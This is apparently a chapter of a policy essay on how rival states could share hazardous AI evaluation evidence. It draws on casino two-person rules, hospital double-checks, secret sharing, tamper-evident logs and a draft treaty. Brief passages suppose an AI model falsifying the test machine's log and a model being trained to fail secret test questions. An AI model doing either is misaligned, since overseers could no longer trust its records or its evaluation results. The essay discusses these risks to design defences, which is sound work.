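Casinos assume that some of their staff will steal. *Preventing Insider Theft* (Bunn and Glynn, 2013) draws on interviews with anonymous security managers at a small number of American casinos and at sites that make or distribute a narcotic with a high street value. It did not measure how much theft each practice prevented. The interviews are still useful because they show what businesses do when they lose money or their licence if a control fails.

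The most relevant practice is choosing the two people from different departments. A casino's vault opens only if a cashier and a security employee agree. When staff count the cash, the pair is typically a cashier and a member of the Gaming Commission, the public regulator. Bunn and Glynn argue that people who have different bosses and rarely meet are less likely to develop the trust that collusion requires, or to share a grievance that might lead them to steal. In 1995, each bunker at Pantex, the Texas plant that stores American nuclear warheads, had two locks. The operations staff kept one key and the security staff kept the other.

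An American and a Chinese assessor would have less in common than a cashier and a regulator, because their governments, careers and grievances would differ. This is probably the closest thing to practical support for pairing rivals, but it rests on the opinions of experienced managers and two researchers. Nobody has compared thefts by mixed pairs with thefts by pairs from one department.

Casinos also separate the people who guard the money from the people who watch the cameras. The surveillance team has its own chain of command and does not report to the general manager, because he could be involved in a theft. Its members have to know how to play every table game, because someone who does not understand a game cannot tell when a dealer is cheating. An AI body could copy both rules by having a small surveillance team report directly to the governing council and requiring its members to pass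 the same technical test as the assessors they watch.

Casinos and drug makers check the material as well as the people. Everyone who hands over or receives cash in a casino signs for the amount. Drug makers weigh the active ingredient when it leaves the vault and again when it reaches the production line, so that a shortage shows up even if two workers have agreed to hide it. The equivalent for model weights would be to measure how much data leaves the test machine, since a team that should be taking away a few pages of scores has no reason to send out 400 gigabytes.

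The casino managers admitted that their systems had gaps. By one estimate, a cashier could probably steal a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed, and casinos accept such losses because preventing them would cost more. Dealers have hidden chips by sleight of hand despite cameras and short sleeves. A body that assesses hazardous AI evidence could not tolerate small leaks the way casinos tolerate small thefts.

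Heavy surveillance may also discourage people from reporting what they know. Casino managers doubted that ordinary employees would report anything short of obvious misconduct, though several said anonymous tip lines were among their most productive security programmes. Reporting was weak in the Sandia cases too. None of the seven nuclear sites had a strong habit of reporting, and investigators sometimes ignored the reports they received. In 1982 the former wife of Glenn Souther, a US Navy photographer, reported that he was spying for the Soviet Union. Investigators discounted her account, and he spied for three more years.

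### Double-checking in hospitals

Medicine offers a better test of whether a second person notices mistakes, because researchers can count errors on hospital wards. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. The second nurse may work out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer (an independent check) or may already know what answer to expect (a "primed" check).

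Systematic reviews have found little evidence that double-checking by nurses reduces errors. In 2012 Zayed Alsulami and colleagues reviewed 16 articles and found only one randomised trial in a clinical setting. In that trial, errors fell by about 29 per cent, from 2.98 to 2.12 per thousand doses, when two nurses checked instead of one. The reviewers did not think this was enough to settle the question. A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues covered 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule. Across the studies that measured compliance, nurses carried out the required checks between 52 and 97 per cent of the time.

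A lack of independence may explain part of the disappointing result. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses to hospitalized children. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but almost never independently, and their primed checks prevented errors no better than single checks. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, perhaps because something about the dose had made them pay attention.

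Nurses try to help each other avoid honest mistakes, whereas a disloyal assessor would be trying to hide something. A rival might watch more closely than a nurse watches a friend, but would have the harder job of catching deliberate concealment. The hospital studies don't cover deterrence, which may be the main benefit of having a second assessor in the room. They do provide another reason for assessors to give sealed individual verdicts, because someone who has already heard a colleague's score is likely to agree with it.

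### Whether a rival would be a better partner

Familiarity weakens a two-person rule because people stop checking colleagues they like. Bunn and Sagan warn of a "halo effect", in which managers tend to assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. One of the two bodyguards who killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 was her personal favourite. Both were Sikhs, and she had recently ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. She had refused to remove her Sikh guards because removing them would have damaged her claim to be secular. She could have kept them and paired each with a guard from another community, although a gunman can fire before his partner reacts.

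A partner from a rival country would start out more suspicious than a compatriot and would have to answer to a suspicious government at home. That should keep the pair watching each other for longer, especially if the body rotates partners often. Rivalry probably helps more with this weakness than with any other.

Mixing nationalities also helps reduce deference to rank, provided the body manages the team properly. The Russian factory director could coerce his subordinates because he controlled their jobs. An American team leader has no such power over a Chinese assessor whose career depends on the Chinese government. But the Polish captains in Vietnam tended to defer to Canadian majors and Indian colonels even though they served different governments. Each member of a pair should therefore hold the same grade, and either should be able to stop a test without asking the team leader.

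Waivers under time pressure are harder to prevent. Managers often encourage staff to bend security rules to meet a deadline, and tired staff are easily persuaded. Bunn and Sagan report that nuclear guards in both the United States and Russia have turned off intrusion detectors because they were tired of checking false alarms. A rival would be more likely than a compatriot to object to a shortcut that helped the other side, but two tired rivals might still agree to leave the machine unlocked so that both could finish work sooner.

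Requiring the two people to come from rival countries also makes a waiver more tempting, because fewer people can serve as the second person. The six assessors in the earlier example include two Americans and two Chinese, who can form two rival pairs at a time. If each pair works a separate eight-hour shift, the machine can be open for 16 hours a day. If one American falls ill, that drops to eight, and the team may ask to let the French assessor fill in once. A government could also cut the hours by calling an assessor home to delay the finding. The body would need trained substitutes from both countries and a rule that the machine stays locked when no proper pair is available.

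Rivalry between partners does not help if one cannot understand what the other is doing. It may even make that problem worse, because a government may choose an assessor for loyalty rather than skill, and two people working in a second language will miss things. A rule adopted in aviation had a similar weakness. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane. Many regulators and airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant had to come in whenever a pilot left. The attendant could open the door for the captain, but probably could not tell a dangerous autopilot setting from a normal one. By 2017, Germanwings and other German airlines had dropped the rule.

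An AI body could test both members of each pair on the same equipment before giving them access to a real model. For example, it could plant a forbidden command in a practice session and see whether the observer stops it. Anyone who misses it would need more training, whichever government had sent them.

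## Shared keys and tamper-evident logs

People from rival states who monitor each other can miss a forbidden command or, when tired, agree to leave a machine unlocked. Cryptography can enforce a two-person rule without depending on anyone's alertness, because a file stays unreadable until enough people help to open it. It can also reveal later changes to a record, and each government can check the calculations itself.

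Ordinary locks are a poor way to require several members of a large group to open something together. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir proposed an algebraic method instead.

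### Dividing a secret

Shamir's scheme divides a secret using the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, so the secret is f(0). The arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. The three holders receive f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14.

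Suppose the first and third holders meet. Their shares differ by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from the first holder's share, 8, gives the secret, 5.

The first holder knows only that the line passes through 8 when x is 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If the secret were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 is 25, which wraps around to 8. Each number from 0 to 16 fits with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has. A real key would be far longer, so that nobody could try every possibility.

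For a three-of-five scheme, the dealer uses a quadratic curve instead of a line, because three points are needed to determine the curve. The dealer can also issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new line or curve. With a slope of 7, for example, the shares of the secret 5 become 12, 2 and 9. A spy who stole the first holder's old share, 8, and the third holder's new share, 9, would calculate the secret as 16 instead of 5. Shamir recommends changing the shares often for this reason.

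The basic scheme has two weaknesses when the holders distrust each other. One is that a holder can submit a false share. If the third holder submits 15 instead of 14, the calculation gives 13 and the file stays locked, but the third holder has now seen the first holder's 8 and can privately work out the real secret. Cryptographers have since added checks that expose a false share.

The other weakness is that the dealer knows the secret. To avoid this, each holder can pick a random number and deal shares of it to the whole group, themselves included. Each holder then adds up the shares they receive, and the total is their share of a combined number that nobody has seen.

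Shamir thought threshold schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse the group. A simple threshold may still not satisfy governments. If two Americans, two Chinese and one Brazilian each hold a share, and any three shares open the file, neither the Americans nor the Chinese can open it alone, but the Chinese and Brazilian holders can open it without the Americans. The body could let an American escort block the theft of an American model's weights by splitting the key into two parts, both required, then giving one to the escort and dividing the other among everyone else.

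### Using a key without assembling it

When holders combine their shares to rebuild a key, whoever does the calculation has the whole key and could keep a copy, then open every other file locked with it without asking the holders again. Shamir describes a device for signing company cheques that reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device contains no secrets between uses, so anyone can inspect it. The executives still have to trust it to destroy the key, much as inspectors have to trust an information barrier to erase its readings.

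With threshold decryption, nobody ever assembles the key. Each holder uses a share to do part of the unlocking and sends only the result. Suppose opening a file means raising a number c from the file to the power of the key, which is 5. The first and third holders multiply their shares, 8 and 14, by weights of 10 and 8, which are not secret because they depend only on which holders take part. The first holder gets 80, which wraps around at 17 to 12, and sends c¹². The third gets 112, which wraps around to 10, and sends c¹⁰. Multiplying the two results gives c²². In a suitably chosen number system, the powers also wrap around at 17, so c²² equals c⁵, which opens the file.

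Neither holder has revealed a share, and nobody has calculated 5. With numbers this small, an eavesdropper could work back from c¹² to 12, but at the sizes used in practice there is no known way to do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The holders have to cooperate again for each file, so agreeing to open one transcript does not open the rest.

Threshold decryption protects the key but not the decrypted file. A computer running a large model generally needs the weights in readable form, so someone who controls that computer may be able to copy them without a key. This is another reason to have specialists from several countries inspect the machine.

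### Records that nobody can quietly alter

A tamper-evident log relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and with a good hashing method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A French-led team used hashes to protect copies of Iraqi hard drives.

Each entry in the log includes the hash of the previous one. Suppose entry 41 records that an American and a Chinese assessor opened a transcript at 14:05, and entry 42 includes the hash of entry 41. If someone later changes the time in entry 41, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 42. A forger who controls the log could recalculate every later hash within seconds, so other parties need their own copies of the original hashes. If the American and Chinese governments already have the hash of entry 60, they can detect the forgery because entry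 60 in the forged log will have a different hash.

The governments need only the latest hash to detect a change to any earlier entry, and it reveals practically nothing about the evidence. They would still need a full copy of the log somewhere to find out what the altered entry originally contained. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who proposed linking records by hashes in 1991, later founded a company that printed a hash in *The New York Times* every week, so a forger would have had to replace newspapers in libraries around the world to hide a change.

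Whoever runs the log could still send one version to Washington and another to Beijing, so the two governments have to compare hashes with each other. They also need new hashes often. If the body sends them once a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite the latest entries.

An AI model that controlled the test machine could write a false record from the start, and the hash chain would preserve it without revealing that it was false. A separate device that the model cannot reach should therefore record the commands.

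A log also cannot record what a reader remembers, whom she tells or whether she photographed the screen. It shows whose card opened the file, but not always who used it. If all six assessors read a training method and a competitor adopts it a year later, the log can identify all six as possible sources but cannot show which of them, if any, leaked it. A log is more useful for detecting a skewed finding, because it can show that an assessor stopped after three attempts when the rules required twenty.

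### The internet's root key

The domain name system converts names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers can check that an answer is genuine through a chain of digital signatures that starts with one root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key as part of a set of functions called IANA.

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a device that holds the root key works only after three of seven "crypto officers" have inserted their smartcards, and at least three must stay while it is active. The officers must come from separate organisations with no connection to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists citizens of Brazil, Canada, Nepal and the United States among the people who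 have held these and related posts. But the policy requires independence from particular organisations and is not designed to balance rival states.

Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes, but the risk is limited because the cards are locked in safe deposit boxes at the site. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires two keys for each box, one held by the officer and one by the ceremony administrator, the staff member who runs the ceremony. The administrator may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without an internal witness.

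The administrator follows a script, and the witness records any departure from it. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, two other people open the safes and an outside auditor attends. According to slides by Ondřej Filip, there are four ceremonies a year, and one in May 2022 took 14 people six hours. An international body that took the same care every time it opened a model would need a lot of staff.

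IANA publishes a lot about each ceremony. For example, *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) offers the script, camera footage, signing logs, and the signing computer's operating system with its hash. The organisers can publish all this because the only real secret is the key, which nobody needs to see. AI assessors could not broadcast a session in which a model explains how to make a weapon, but they could give several governments the hash of a sealed recording.

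The three cards unlock a device that already contains the complete key, so routine ceremonies do not use secret sharing. A thief who could read the device's memory would not need any cards, so the policy requires certified secure hardware. Secret sharing is used for disaster recovery, with seven other representatives each holding a share of a key that protects the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key, and each must prove every year that they still have their share.

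#### Keeping the key available

The organisers try to have at least four officers at each ceremony in case one cannot take part. They also kept the day after the August 2026 ceremony free, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). In an emergency, officers may have to travel at 48 to 72 hours' notice. They must also submit documents for a background check every five years, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, so the cards have not replaced vetting.

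In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA revised its policy to cover signing further ahead when there is reason to doubt that later ceremonies can take place. The operator holds back the extra signatures until they are due. Signing ahead makes the system less likely to stop but leaves the operator with approved signatures to guard. Pre-approving several AI tests would create a similar risk, because someone could use the approvals after circumstances had changed.

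Both ceremony sites are in the United States, one in Virginia and one in California, and some officers need American visas to reach them. The US government could therefore prevent the key from being used by excluding enough officers or closing the buildings. China would have good reason to object to that arrangement for AI evidence. A second site outside the United States would help, but an American company would then have to let a copy of its weights leave the country.

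The system has nevertheless carried out a difficult operation recently. In October 2026, ICANN reported that it had replaced the root key as planned.

### An election lost with a key

In autumn 2025, members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of people who study such systems professionally, voted for three directors and four officers using Helios, an electronic voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held a separate private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys, so no two trustees could secretly work out the outcome or read individual votes.

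One trustee then permanently lost his key. In its announcement of 21 November, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association annulled the election and held another, with voting until 20 December. It also promised to require only two of the three trustees in future and to give them a written procedure. Heise online's *WTF* noted that the lower threshold slightly weakens security, since two trustees can now collude. The new election presumably worked, as IACR has since listed a president for 2026 to 2028.

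To put rough numbers on the trade-off, suppose each holder independently has a 0.05 chance of losing a share and the same 0.02 chance of disloyalty as in the earlier examples:

| Shares needed | Too few shares left to open the file | Enough disloyal holders to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 0.14 | 0.000008 |
| Two of three | 0.007 | 0.0012 |
| Three of five | 0.0012 | 0.00008 |
| Five of seven | 0.004 | about 1 in 15 million |

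IACR's change to a two-of-three threshold makes a lost result about 20 times less likely and successful collusion about 150 times more likely. That is sensible for a learned society, but an international body guarding model weights might prefer three of five, which makes both loss and collusion less likely than two of three does. Adding people who each hold one key share does not increase the risk of a leak the way adding readers does, because a single share reveals nothing.

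The figures are too optimistic if governments control some of the holders. In the three-of-five scheme with two Americans, two Chinese and one Brazilian, the US government could order both Americans to withhold their shares. All three remaining holders would then have to be available, and the chance of failure would return to 0.14.

The accidental loss of a key share delayed IACR by about a month. An AI assessor who wanted to bury an unwelcome result could claim to have lost a share the same way, and there is no cryptographic way to tell a lost share from a hidden one. The agreement therefore needs a default outcome for lost shares as well as for deadlocked votes.

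### Two-person approval at AI companies

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would apply stricter safeguards, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, whereas an international body would have to worry about governments.

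Anthropic's earlier post *Frontier Model Security* set out the idea. Nobody has standing access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even young AI companies without large resources could do this.

Unlike a divided key, such approval relies on software to check whether the second person has agreed, so someone who can change the software may be able to skip the check. Both people also work for the same company, so an executive could pressure them both.

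Anthropic also lists limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which can slow a thief who has got past the approval check. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying 400 gigabytes would take more than four and a half days, which gives security staff time to notice.

Outsiders have questioned whether Anthropic's protections cover everyone who can reach the weights. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets its safety commitments, excludes some attacks by insiders from those the ASL-3 standard must withstand. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that "insiders" means Anthropic's own employees and not staff at Amazon or Google, whose data centres process the weights. If so, Anthropic has to protect the weights from those staff too. Someone at Anthropic replied that their impression was that it did,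 but admitted not knowing all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

Neither the company's description nor this exchange is outside verification. The NSA told Congress that it had completed most of its security measures, but auditors then found unlocked server racks. To test Anthropic's claim, an auditor would need to try copying a dummy set of weights without approval, both from an employee's account and from a partner's data centre. The auditor would also need the approval records, because approval is a weak check if colleagues accept every request within seconds.

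## Proposals and trials for AI evidence

Anthropic has a second employee approve access to a model's weights, but under an international agreement that second person might have to come from a rival state. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show how this could work in a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

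Their draft regulates training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead under supervision, and smaller ones need no permission. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their inspectors would therefore mostly check how a company trains a model. The six assessors in the earlier example have to decide whether a finished model is dangerous, but similar access rules could work for both groups.

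### Two inspectors at the data centre

Before a supervised run, the host government must report it to the treaty's technical body and provide all the training code and data. The body's staff may read the data only under supervision, with their access logged and protections against copying. If they do not get enough access, the body may refuse the run. The draft does not specify who keeps the log, so a final treaty should require hashes of the log to be sent regularly to both governments.

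Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and both must be physically present. Either may refuse or demand changes. This two-person rule, applied to rivals, makes a dangerous run hard to start because both inspectors would have to miss or ignore the danger. But if each inspector wrongly refused one in five harmless runs, independently of the other, the rule would block 36 per cent of them.

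An inspector might also refuse approval in order to slow a competitor. The threat of retaliation would discourage the United States and China from doing this to each other, as long as both have about as many runs to lose. It would not protect anyone else, since a French company, for example, would need both inspectors' approval, but France could not threaten to block an American or Chinese run in return.

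The draft treaty lets either the United States or China prevent a run from starting. Once a run has started, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, but the two countries, which are the only initial members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the body's decisions. Either country could therefore veto a pause in a run it hosts.

Inspectors may not remove storage devices or data from the site, which makes theft harder. But the weights can still leave legally, because the host must give the technical body, on request, copies of the model saved during and after training. The article that sets up the body has no nationality rule for its staff, so an American company would have to trust a second group of people, chosen by someone else, with the same weights.

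#### Auditors and challenge teams

The draft allows the United States and China to place embedded auditors in selected organisations, including former AI research groups and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. An auditor who spends months in an office learns things that a visitor would miss, such as which experiments failed and which researchers have stopped publishing. This knowledge makes secret research harder to hide, but it also gives the auditor more information that they could disclose. The draft does not require the two countries' auditors to work together. To observe each other, they would have to see the same files and attend the same meetings.

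For suspected violations, the draft provides for challenge inspections by a team that both the inspected and the requesting state have approved. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both states' nationals from such teams, but the draft would let them serve if both governments agreed. Findings from a team that both sides approved should be hard to dismiss. However, each side could also reject the inspectors it fears most, including the best testers, as Iran did with experienced nuclear inspectors. If two governments each independently rejected half of a list of 60 inspectors, about 15 would remain.

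The host has 24 hours to admit the team. During that time, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but these searches would not catch a file sent over a network. Moving 400 gigabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second would take less than seven minutes.

A more serious weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. They left out that rule, which would do the most to make inspections hard to block.

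### What the unfiltered-information clause leaves secret

Another clause undermines many of these protections by requiring the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it "receives or generates", without filtering or withholding any of it. Having inspectors leave without any files may protect very little if the body later sends both governments its own notes on the same training code.

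A later clause bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Lawyers usually let a specific rule override a general one, which would prevent China from getting an American model's weights. The rule for test results is less clear, because under the later clause the body "may" give officials a summary, which implies a choice, while the unfiltered-information clause gives it none. A final treaty would have to specify which clause prevails.

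Challenge inspectors may give the body only information relevant to the agreement, and sensitive sites, such as military data centres, can use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. But an inspector who represents a government will presumably report to it directly, whatever he leaves out of the official record. Other governments have no right to the unfiltered material, though the council may invite some of them to its discussions and show them what they need. The two leading powers would thus learn far more about other countries than those countries would learn about them, much as the Security Council's permanent members did with Iraq's declaration in 2002.

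Sharing everything can reasonably be defended. Each rival could check the evidence itself and would not have to suspect the body's staff of hiding anything. The draft also makes the shared secrets less valuable. Supervised runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so a company with a secret method could not lawfully use it in one. The permitted models would be fairly small, and the drafters think models that size are not yet dangerous.

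That defence does not apply to an agreement with a capability-based trigger, under which companies would keep inventing methods and testers would collect transcripts about weapons. Such a body could instead send both governments every score, every access log and a hash of each hazardous file. A government that doubted a score could then ask for a named expert to read the file on site.

### Checking evidence without reading it

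Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out that without special tools, a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about what it is computing. A Chinese assessor, for example, could watch an American server rack for a week without knowing which model was running on it.

Before drafting the treaty, Scher surveyed possible tools with Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They discuss how one country could trust the results of tests on another country's model. The first country would need to know that the testers had the right model, that neither side could steal the other's secrets and that the tests measured the right thing.

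One tool for this is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter while it is working. The company loads its encrypted weights, and the international body loads its encrypted questions. The chip runs only the testing program that both sides approved beforehand. It then releases the score and a signed statement containing hashes of the program and the weights. The body can compare hashes to check that the tested model is the one the company trained or plans to release. If everything works, neither side sees what the other loaded.

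Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the method already works on some recent Nvidia chips, on a limited scale and for computations of low sensitivity. It says the most sensitive computations would need serious investment in data centre security. China might also doubt a signed statement from an American company's chip.

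Even with better chips, assessment would still need human judgement. A fixed program can mark multiple-choice answers, but it cannot spend a day trying to get a model to answer questions it refuses, or recognise that a strange answer would work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides might one day trust an AI system to carry out the tests, though this depends on favourable advances in the technology. For now, protected chips are most useful for showing that a company has tested the right model and for running routine tests, while people still have to read the transcripts that decide difficult cases.

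#### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper on how the United States and China might verify each other's AI commitments. They discuss turning broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

The mechanisms in Scher and Thiergart's survey fit these categories fairly well. Inspections, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes are oversight. A signed statement that a particular program ran on a particular model is a kind of proof. A limit on how much data can enter or leave a group of chips could count as infrastructure. Under such a limit, the chips could be used to answer questions but not to join a large training run elsewhere.

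Each approach reduces some need for trust but creates another. Oversight requires trust in the inspectors. Proof depends on the chip and the testing program, so specialists from both countries would have to examine them, as British and Norwegian scientists did with their information barrier. With infrastructure, both sides must trust whoever installs and maintains it. A mixed-nationality team is therefore useful even if no assessor reads a transcript, because rivals can watch each other build and install the checking equipment. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop such mechanisms that both trust.

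Proof also attracts interest in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, favours tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can prove something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists both audit trails that are hard to falsify and protections for whistleblowers, and says that reports from developers cannot replace outside checks.

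The main dispute is about timing. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research, but that physical access can often take their place. A government would therefore have to admit more foreign inspectors to get an agreement soon, or wait for better technology. The taxonomy *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, or analyse the legal and commercial barriers, which it says may matter sooner than the technical ones.

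### What governments and companies have tried

In late 2024, the American and British national AI institutes worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around their release. Each ran its own tests, which covered biology and hacking, and they published joint reports. This is useful experience in handling hazardous material across a border, but the two countries are close allies that have shared intelligence for decades.

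The wider network of institutes has a similar limitation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, listed its members as the United States, Britain, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the European Union's AI Office, but not China. Belfield suggested that an international AI agency could grow out of this network. The agency's first staff would then know one another and share methods, but China would be joining an organisation that American partners had already designed.

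Rival companies have also tested each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, and *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do it again in 2026. The 2025 tests and the 2026 plan both covered public models, so neither company had to show the other its unreleased work.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Zhao told The Indian Express that under Amodei's proposal, an evaluator would have an employee's level of access while a model is still in training and could test whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold.

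More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to embed evaluators from several organisations, let them publish disagreements and give them the same access as highly privileged employees. They also ask that no evaluator's pay depend on the findings, and that companies protect evaluators from retaliation and let them speak directly to the board. Under the proposal, companies could withhold sensitive details from publication only through a time-limited process.

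Several of these conditions, such as published disagreements and pay that does not depend on the findings, would also suit an international body. But the letter mainly addresses companies' influence over evaluators, and none of its conditions concerns nationality. A single evaluator with employee-level access could disclose as much as a senior employee, so companies should apply their two-person approval rules to evaluators too.

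An American company might need an export licence before giving one of these posts to a Chinese national, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, according to Scher and colleagues. In China, according to Zhao, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that officials have been sent into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of advanced models, but these officials work for the Chinese state.

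No government or company has publicly reported showing hazardous AI evidence to nationals of rival states. Existing trials test cooperation between allies, or between companies in one country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, suggests a more modest step for the United States and China: sharing approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens. They could do this without showing each other any model's answers.

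### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose an employee reports that an American company's unreleased model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The international body sends the same six assessors as before: two American, two Chinese, one French and one Brazilian. This time one of the Americans and one of the Chinese are biologists.

The team first has to define "dangerous help" in a way it can measure. It might ask whether the model raises the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory planning tasks correctly, and set the threshold at an increase of 20 percentage points. In an invented example, 22 of 40 volunteers succeed with the model and 10 of another 40 succeed with only an internet search, a difference of 30 points. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 points. An American assessor could honestly say that the test has not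 shown that the model exceeds the threshold, while a Chinese assessor could honestly say that it probably does. The body should decide before the test whether a best estimate above the threshold is enough to conclude that the model exceeds it.

Increasing the number of volunteers from 40 to 160 would roughly halve the uncertainty, but all 160 would then be using the model. If each had a 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance of at least one leaker would be 96%, compared with 55% for 40 users. The volunteers should therefore work only on harmless tasks that require similar skills.

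Harmless tasks cannot show whether the model would answer questions about real weapons, so the two biologists ask it such questions themselves. The French assessor draws 50 questions from a bank of 500, written by outside experts in five countries. If one country's experts secretly gave their 100 questions to the company, it could train the model to fail them, and about ten would be among the 50 drawn. That might change a close result but would be unlikely to hide a very capable model.

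The biologists ask each question in several ways and collect 200 answers. They mark the answers separately against an agreed guide and seal their marks before comparing them. If they disagree about 15 answers, a third biologist reads only those. This biologist should come from a neutral country and need not be one of the six assessors. The other assessors see the marks and the reasoning but not the recipes, and then all six vote.

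Because the Biological Weapons Convention binds all its members equally, the body need not restrict the transcripts to the great powers. It should choose readers who can judge the answers while learning as little as possible from them. Biodefence experts may meet both conditions.

| Evidence | Who must see it | Main controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody, since a machine can run them | Two codes, one held by an American escort, and a limit on outgoing data | Someone who controls the machine copies the weights while the model is running |
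| Training methods | Nobody at first, then one rival pair if the team suspects that the company trained the model to fail | Reading on site under mutual observation, with no copies | Either reader remembers the method and reports it at home |
| Test transcripts | The two biologists, and a third for disputed answers | Sealed separate marks and logged joint access | A reader remembers a recipe, or both misjudge an answer that nobody else reads |
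| Working exploits | Nobody, unless the model attacks software during the test, then one rival pair of security experts | Two-person rule and an immediate warning to the software's maker | A government uses the flaw before users install a fix |
| Secret test questions | The experts who wrote them, the assessor who draws them and the two biologists | A random draw, and new questions for every assessment | The company recovers the questions from its own machine and trains its next model to fail them |

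After the vote, the body must decide what to do with the transcripts. Destroying them would protect the recipes but leave no way to re-examine the finding, as happened with South Africa's nuclear records. The body could instead encrypt the transcripts and store them at the company's site, split the key among several holders under a threshold scheme, and give each government a hash. A later team could then check the marks without anyone sending the recipes abroad.

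### Objections and replies

#### Nobody can take knowledge back

An assessor who reads a hazardous recipe will still know it after the visit. The procedure for the biological case therefore limits the full transcripts to two people who probably know much of the content already. Cryptography could reduce the number of readers further. A Lawfare article explains that one country can run an agreed program on its own secret data and prove to another country that the result is valid, revealing only the result. This works if everyone accepts the program as a fair test, but someone still has to read answers to check that it is fair.

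These replies are weaker for training methods. The experts best able to understand a company's method also come from the countries that would gain most from it. An assessor could promise not to work for a competitor for two years, but she could still brief a ministry the next day. The safest course is to test the finished model and examine its training methods only if there is evidence that the company has tampered with the test.

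#### Few states have qualified assessors

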